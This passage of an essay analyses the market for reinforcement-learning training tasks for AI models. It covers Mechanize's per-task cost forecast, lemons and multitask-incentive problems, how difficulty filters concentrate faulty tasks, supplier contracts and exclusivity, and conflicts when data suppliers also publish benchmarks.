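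They then estimate how much computing a task uses. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task produced about 20,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). In their experience the newest training tasks already took about 100,000, and Epoch AI had observed that attempts were getting five times longer each year. They therefore expected 500,000 tokens within a year. For the price they used the $15 per million output tokens that customers paid for Grok 4, a model from xAI, on the grounds that a developer could sell the same computing power at that price instead of training with it. They took 64 attempts per task from the training of DeepSeek-R1. One training run then costs

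500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task.

Erdil and colleagues assume each task is used five times, because developers use tasks in research runs as well as in the final one. This brings the total to $2,400, or $7.50 for each of 320 attempts, rather than the $38 you get by dividing the total by the 64 attempts in a single run. At the 2025 figure of 100,000 tokens per attempt, five uses would total $480, which fits their claim that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient.

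Their last premise is that tasks and computing are complements, so a developer that spends too little on one wastes money on the other. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense if the developer then spends $2,400 training on it. They concluded that developers would probably soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models, and that suppliers would rely less on generated tasks and low-paid contractors and more on full-time experts. This conclusion also describes Mechanize's own business, so the premises need checking.

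### Does saving on tasks waste computing?

The list price of a token is higher than its cost because it includes the seller's profit. If a developer's own cost is a third of the list price, the $2,400 falls to $800. A developer forgoes revenue at the full list price only if it could have sold all the computing power it used in training.

Critics who discussed the estimate online raised this point and, more importantly, noted that developers train on many small tasks as well as long ones. One critic guessed that even a hard software task needs 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 per task. Another participant replied that 500,000 tokens is not unusual for a hard task and that some attempts use millions. The critic accepted that the gap was smaller for the hardest tasks, but still expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on training with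 them. Developers can order more computing from an established industry, but production of good environments is difficult to expand quickly.

Even if the $2,400 figure is right, the expensive task is not necessarily the better purchase. Suppose a $200 task has a 74 per cent chance of being sound, roughly the rate in SWE-bench Pro, and a $2,000 task has an assumed 95 per cent chance.

| | Cheap task | Expensive task |
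|---|---|---|
| Price | $200 | $2,000 |
| Computing over five uses | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Chance that the task is sound | 74% | 95% |
| Total cost per sound task | $3,514 | $4,632 |

The cheap tasks are still the better deal, and would remain so until computing cost about $6,100 per task. The buyer could also check cheap tasks before training on them. If a check cost $55 per task, about what the engineers' hours on SWE-bench Pro would have cost, and caught every fault, each sound task would cost about $2,750 in all. No check catches every fault, but the buyer could make many mistakes in checking before the expensive task became the better deal.

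The calculation counts a faulty task only as lost money, although some faults also made models worse in the training experiments. It also assumes that a sound cheap task teaches a model as much as a sound expensive one, which Erdil and colleagues would dispute. Their case therefore depends more on what a model can learn from an elaborate task than on how often cheap tasks are broken. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing tasks at different prices.

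A higher price may not buy better graders. It can also pay for exclusive rights, fast delivery or a specialist's hourly rate, none of which makes a test more accurate.

### The forecast and the prices since

Early in 2026, about halfway through the forecast year, Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000. *Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to the trade by the investment firm Sapphire Ventures, gives a somewhat higher range of several hundred to several thousand dollars, and well above that for complex software tasks. Sapphire thanks Besiroglu of Mechanize for his help with the guide, so it is not fully independent evidence for his forecast.

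The forecast may have been right about the most demanding coding tasks, but a typical task probably cost less. One of the online critics thought it overstated average spending tenfold or more, which would put the average at a few hundred dollars per task, near the bottom of both ranges. Neither range gives an average or the price of the tasks used to train flagship models.

Despite the predicted move away from quantity, developers seem to have added expensive tasks without giving up cheap ones. Reflection's nearly one million tasks were a mix of bought, open and generated ones. At $2,000 each, they would have cost about $2 billion, so most were probably much cheaper. Kourabi and Patel also expected the largest developers to run automated pipelines that turn code changes into tasks.

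Mechanize's own cost per task is probably above the range it predicted, "a few thousand dollars". A job advertisement for a junior software engineer at Mechanize, reposted by the recruitment site Aplyr, offers a base salary of $300,000. A typical task takes one engineer roughly a week, so the salary alone comes to about $5,800 per task, before bonuses, equity or the cost of running models. Mechanize must either charge more than the predicted range or sell the same task more than once. With three customers, each would have to pay about $1,900 to cover the salary.

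### When buyers cannot see quality

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains how poor goods can drive out good ones. The seller of a used car knows whether it is reliable, but the buyer does not and will pay only what an average car is worth. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they stop selling. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, which lowers the price buyers will pay.

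The same could happen with coding tasks. Suppose a sound task is worth $2,000 to a buyer and costs $1,200 to make, while a carelessly made one costs $200 and is worth nothing. If half the tasks are sound and buyers cannot tell which, a task is worth $1,000 on average. No buyer will pay more than that, so careful suppliers lose at least $200 on every sale and leave the market. Only carelessly made tasks remain, although buyers and careful suppliers would both have gained from trading sound ones at any price between $1,200 and $2,000.

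A buyer can run a coding task and discover within minutes that its container fails to build or that its tests reject the reference solution, so a supplier gains little by hiding such faults. Akerlof's used-car problem applies better to unstated requirements and weak tests, which the buyer notices only by trying other solutions.

The developer can learn more about a task than the supplier that wrote it, because it may have a stronger unreleased model and thousands of attempts to examine. A supplier that has run only its reference solution does not know how many other correct solutions its tests would reject. If the developer does not share what it finds, the supplier will repeat the mistake in the next delivery, even if it is honest.

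Akerlof discussed guarantees and brand names as remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality. A supplier of tasks could promise a refund for every fault the buyer finds. This guarantee would cost a careless supplier more than a careful one, so offering it would give buyers some evidence that the supplier is careful.

### Paying for what is easy to count

Even a buyer that can see some aspects of quality may encourage the wrong ones. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some parts of the work. If the employer pays generously for those parts, workers neglect the others, so a fixed wage can produce better work than a bonus. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time on anything the tests leave out.

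Suppliers and buyers can easily count tasks and measure how often models solve them, but measuring whether a grader would accept every reasonable solution is much harder. *RL Environments are Worthless*, an article by the supplier Chakra Labs, lists four criteria for a good task: it should be difficult, realistic, reliably verifiable and hard to hack. The article quantifies only difficulty, reporting that developers generally expect a "pass@5" below 30 per cent, meaning that a model has less than a 30 per cent chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts. If the attempts are independent, the model's chance of success on each one must be below about 7 per cent.

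An impossible task easily meets a requirement that tasks be difficult. A supplier can also make an easy task "difficult" by deleting a sentence from the instruction, which is much quicker than inventing a harder problem. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a task writer who sees the pass rate fall after editing an instruction may be pleased with the result.

The same pressure exists inside a supplier. Mechanize tells prospective engineers in a job advertisement that its expectations "mostly come down to how many tasks you ship per month". It also says that quality assurance is usually the longest part of a task, so an engineer in a hurry could save the most time there. In the advertisement, Mechanize says the best performers can earn more in bonuses than in salary, but does not explain how it calculates the bonuses.

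Mechanize has safeguards against this. Engineers get feedback on every task they submit, and each task must include a detailed explanation, based on many recorded attempts, of why leading models fail it. A failure is acceptable if the model ignored the codebase's conventions, but not if it had no way to know a parameter's name. This requirement makes it harder to pass off an incomplete task description as a difficult task. It works only if reviewers have time to read the explanations, and Mechanize is trying to save them time by automating part of its quality assurance.

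### Payment for delivery, acceptance or improvement

| What the supplier is paid for | How well documented |
|---|---|
| Each task delivered | Interviewees quote prices per task, but the terms for faulty tasks are not public |
| Each task the buyer accepts | Sapphire Ventures describes review before acceptance; payment that depends on it is a plausible inference |
| Measured improvement in a model | Sacra hints at it for one supplier; otherwise hypothetical |

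If a supplier is paid only for delivery, it earns less from the current order when it spends more on checking. Sapphire Ventures describes a more careful arrangement, in which a developer's research team writes a specification that covers the subject, the difficulty and what the grader must check. The supplier then builds the tasks, and the research team tests them before accepting them for training.

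A supplier has more reason to be careful when the buyer finds more of the faults before accepting tasks. Suppose a task sells for $1,000, and $150 of extra checking reduces the chance of a fault from 25 to 5 per cent. If the buyer finds every faulty task and refuses to pay for it, the checking saves the supplier an average of $200 per task, which is more than it costs. If the buyer finds only 30 per cent of faulty tasks, the checking saves $60 and the supplier loses money on it. The checking would then be worthwhile only if each fault the buyer found also cost the supplier more than $1,500 in lost future profit. If the buyer finds only 5 per cent, that amount rises to $14,000.

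A buyer can also require a specific check in the contract. METR's *Quality Assurance*, guidance for people who write evaluation tasks, calls for a blind solve, in which someone unfamiliar with the task attempts it. For software tasks, this person should have at least a few years of programming experience. If the buyer paid only for tasks that had passed this check, the supplier would lose money on a task whose instructions left out a requirement. The supplier should not be the only one choosing the tester, since a colleague who had heard about the task could pass unfairly.

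Paying suppliers for model improvement seems best because it rewards what the buyer ultimately wants. Sacra's company profile *AfterQuery sells capability outcomes* says AfterQuery ties its deliverables to targets for what a model should be able to do. But it also says the price rises with the difficulty of the work and the amount of expert judgement involved, which sounds more like an ordinary project fee. The profile describes no contract under which AfterQuery loses money if the model fails to improve.

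Huzzle Labs, another supplier, advertises "verifiable downstream model improvements". It trained a small model entirely on its own computer-use environments, and the model scored 57.0 on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. The score alone does not show how much the environments contributed, and funding a demonstration does not make the supplier's fee depend on the customer's results.

In the SWE-Gym experiment, the 512 audited tasks produced a gain of 3.9 points, and the original tasks a gain of 1.4. At a hypothetical fee of $100,000 per point, the supplier would earn about $760 per audited task and about $270 per original task. It would have a strong reason to repair its tests, but the supplier would still be paid for the original set, in which many tasks were faulty.

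Tying the supplier's fee to the model's gain on a benchmark would create problems for both companies. The gain depends on the model, the training method and the other data, none of which the supplier controls, and chance alone can move a score by a point or more. A supplier that knows which benchmark determines its fee can write tasks that closely resemble it. If the developer keeps the benchmark secret, the supplier has to trust the developer to report the gain accurately, even though the developer pays less when the reported gain is small. These problems may explain why suppliers so commonly charge per task.

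### How a difficulty filter collects faulty tasks

A buyer that selects only difficult tasks can end up with a higher proportion of faulty ones. In a hypothetical delivery of 1,000 tasks, 100 have tests that reject every correct solution. The other 900 are sound, but only 180 of them are hard for current models. Models also fail the 100 faulty tasks, so a buyer that keeps only the tasks that appear hard keeps all of those along with the 180 sound ones, and the fault rate rises from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent.

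The buyer now keeps only tasks that models rarely or never solve. It discards 720 easy, sound tasks and keeps the 180 hard, sound ones. It also keeps all 100 faulty tasks, because models always fail them. Faulty tasks make up 36 per cent of the 280 that remain, because the filter removes only sound tasks.

Suppose the buyer next requires at least one success in 64 attempts. If the 100 faulty tasks reject every solution, this requirement removes them all, leaving no impossible tasks. If a model solves each of the 180 hard, sound tasks 2 per cent of the time, about 131 of them stay and 49 are lost.

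Real faulty tests often accept some correct solutions. Suppose 30 of the 100 faulty tasks accept a correct solution only if it happens to use the original developers' wording, and models produce such a solution 2 per cent of the time. About 22 of these tasks will pass the requirement, which puts the fault rate at 14 per cent. As in the SWE-Gym experiment, those 22 do more harm than the 78 that the buyer removed.

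Requiring at least one success also makes the buyer much more likely to keep a task with weak tests. Suppose a model correctly solves a very hard task in 0.5 per cent of its attempts. With good tests, the chance of at least one recorded success in 64 attempts is about 27 per cent. If weak tests also accept wrong solutions in 3 per cent of attempts, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

A blind solve can recover some of the hard tasks that models did not solve. In the simpler version of the example, models never solved 149 tasks, of which 100 were faulty and 49 sound. Suppose the buyer pays an engineer $800 for a day's work on each, and the engineer solves 80 per cent of the sound ones. The buyer spends about $119,000 and recovers 39 tasks, at roughly $3,000 each. At that price, discarding every unsolved task and ordering new ones will usually be cheaper. Blind solving makes more sense for the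 supplier, which can do it while writing the task, and for a buyer that needs tasks its current model cannot solve.

### Repeat orders and reputation

A supplier that expects to sell to the same developer for years has good reason to avoid faults that the developer will eventually discover. Most of the trade's revenue comes from a few large companies, so a small supplier can lose much of its business if one customer leaves or if it ends up on one of the blacklists that Chinese buyers reportedly keep. Buyers can rerun coding tests at any time, so they may find an old fault when a stronger model attempts the task.

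This threat works only if the supplier expects future business. If a contract has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each quarter, the supplier can expect nine more quarters on average, compared with only one if the chance is 50 per cent.

andersonbcdefg, a blogger who advises against starting environment companies, gives several reasons to expect a short future. An environment loses its value once models have learned the skill it teaches. Programmers with coding agents can enter the trade easily, and open collections provide free alternatives. The blogger thinks that selling an environment or two makes sense for someone with free time, but not as a lasting business. A seller who plans to leave after one profitable sale has little reason to spend another month repairing graders.

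Competition could also improve quality, because free tasks set a minimum standard that a paid product has to exceed. But if buyers compare suppliers mainly on price and pass rate, more competition could push suppliers to spend less on checks that buyers don't see. If Anthropic did encourage many suppliers to push prices down, as Kourabi and Patel suspect, it would need to measure quality well itself, because interchangeable suppliers have less to gain from a reputation for careful work.

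How a developer organises its purchasing affects how well it keeps track of suppliers' past mistakes. According to Sapphire Ventures, some developers have central data teams that handle both purchasing and quality checks, while others let individual researchers find suppliers. A central team can compare a supplier's latest delivery with its earlier ones. When researchers buy separately, one may order from a supplier that a colleague has just stopped using.

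News of a supplier's bad tasks may also spread slowly between companies, because a developer that described them publicly would reveal what it was training its models to do. A supplier's reputation therefore probably depends on private conversations and on employees who change jobs.

### Exclusive contracts and outside scrutiny

Invisible Technologies, which sells environments, argues that an exclusive environment gives a developer an advantage, unlike one that any competitor can license. Buyers reportedly pay four to five times as much for exclusivity, but they give up the chance that another customer will find a fault first.

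Suppose each buyer independently finds 30 per cent of the faults in a dataset and reports them to the supplier. Four buyers together would find 76 per cent. If the supplier sends every correction to all its customers, each gets a much better dataset than it could have produced alone.

Competing developers may not cooperate like this. A developer that finds a weak test can fix its own copy without telling its rivals, who then train on the flawed version. Each may also check less, hoping the others will do it. An exclusive buyer gets the full benefit of its own checks, and it has more reason to do them because it has paid several times the usual price. Exclusivity therefore reduces the number of companies that examine a task, but the remaining one may check it more carefully.

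Outside researchers could audit the public part of SWE-bench Pro, but they cannot examine a private dataset, even one sold to several developers. A developer that wanted outside scrutiny without losing its advantage could let an independent auditor inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the fault rates. It could also release tasks once they have become too easy for training.

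### Suppliers that also publish benchmarks

Several companies that sell training data also publish benchmarks that the public uses to judge models. Mercor, for example, runs the APEX benchmarks, which according to SiliconANGLE (2026) measure how well models handle real work. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from Mercor calls the company the "primary agentic data vendor to the leading labs". Scale and Datacurve also sell training data and publish benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE respectively.

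Suppliers have good reasons to work on both training and evaluation. People who can write a fair test for training can usually write one for evaluation, and a company that has found a model's weakness is well placed to produce exercises that address it. Publishing a benchmark also exposes a supplier's work to criticism that it would not receive if sold privately, as happened with Scale.

But low scores help sell training data, so the supplier gains from a hard benchmark, even if the difficulty comes from unfair tests. Once a developer has bought the data, the supplier gains if that developer's score rises. It could choose benchmark tasks that resemble its training tasks without copying any of them, and its customers would then climb the ranking faster than developers with equally good models who bought data elsewhere. Apart from the anonymous allegations in the Chinese trade, there is no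 public evidence that suppliers do this deliberately.

The conflict would be easier to judge if suppliers disclosed which ranked developers had bought related training data. Developers can protect themselves by testing what they buy on private tasks from another source, but the public sees only the ranking and cannot run such tests.

Investors who work for a supplier's customers can have divided interests, and some back more than one supplier. Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind, for instance, has invested in both Mechanize and Bespoke Labs.

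### Who pays for a faulty task

A refund covers only part of what a faulty task costs the buyer. If the buyer has spent $2,400 on computing before discovering the fault, a refund of the $200 task price recovers about 8 per cent of its loss. With the same computing cost, a full refund on a $2,000 task recovers about 45 per cent. Neither refund pays for retraining a model that has learned something wrong.

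Even if Mechanize's computing estimate is several times too high, a supplier whose liability ends at the purchase price has too little reason to prevent faults that cost the developer much more. Making the supplier liable for the computing as well would correct this, but few startups could afford the bill. The developer also decides how many attempts to run and whether to check the tasks beforehand, so it could waste money at the supplier's expense. A more practical, though hypothetical, contract might require the developer to run agreed checks before training and the supplier to provide replacements worth several times the price of any faulty task.

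Responsibility is also hard to assign when the fault lies in how two companies' systems work together. In 2026, security tests of AI models by an outside firm, Irregular, went wrong, and the failure was attributed to misconfiguration. Those tests were evaluations, but a coding task bought for training can fail in a comparable way if the container works on the supplier's machines and the developer's settings give it too little memory or open access to the internet. Unless the contract specifies those settings, each company can reasonably blame the other.
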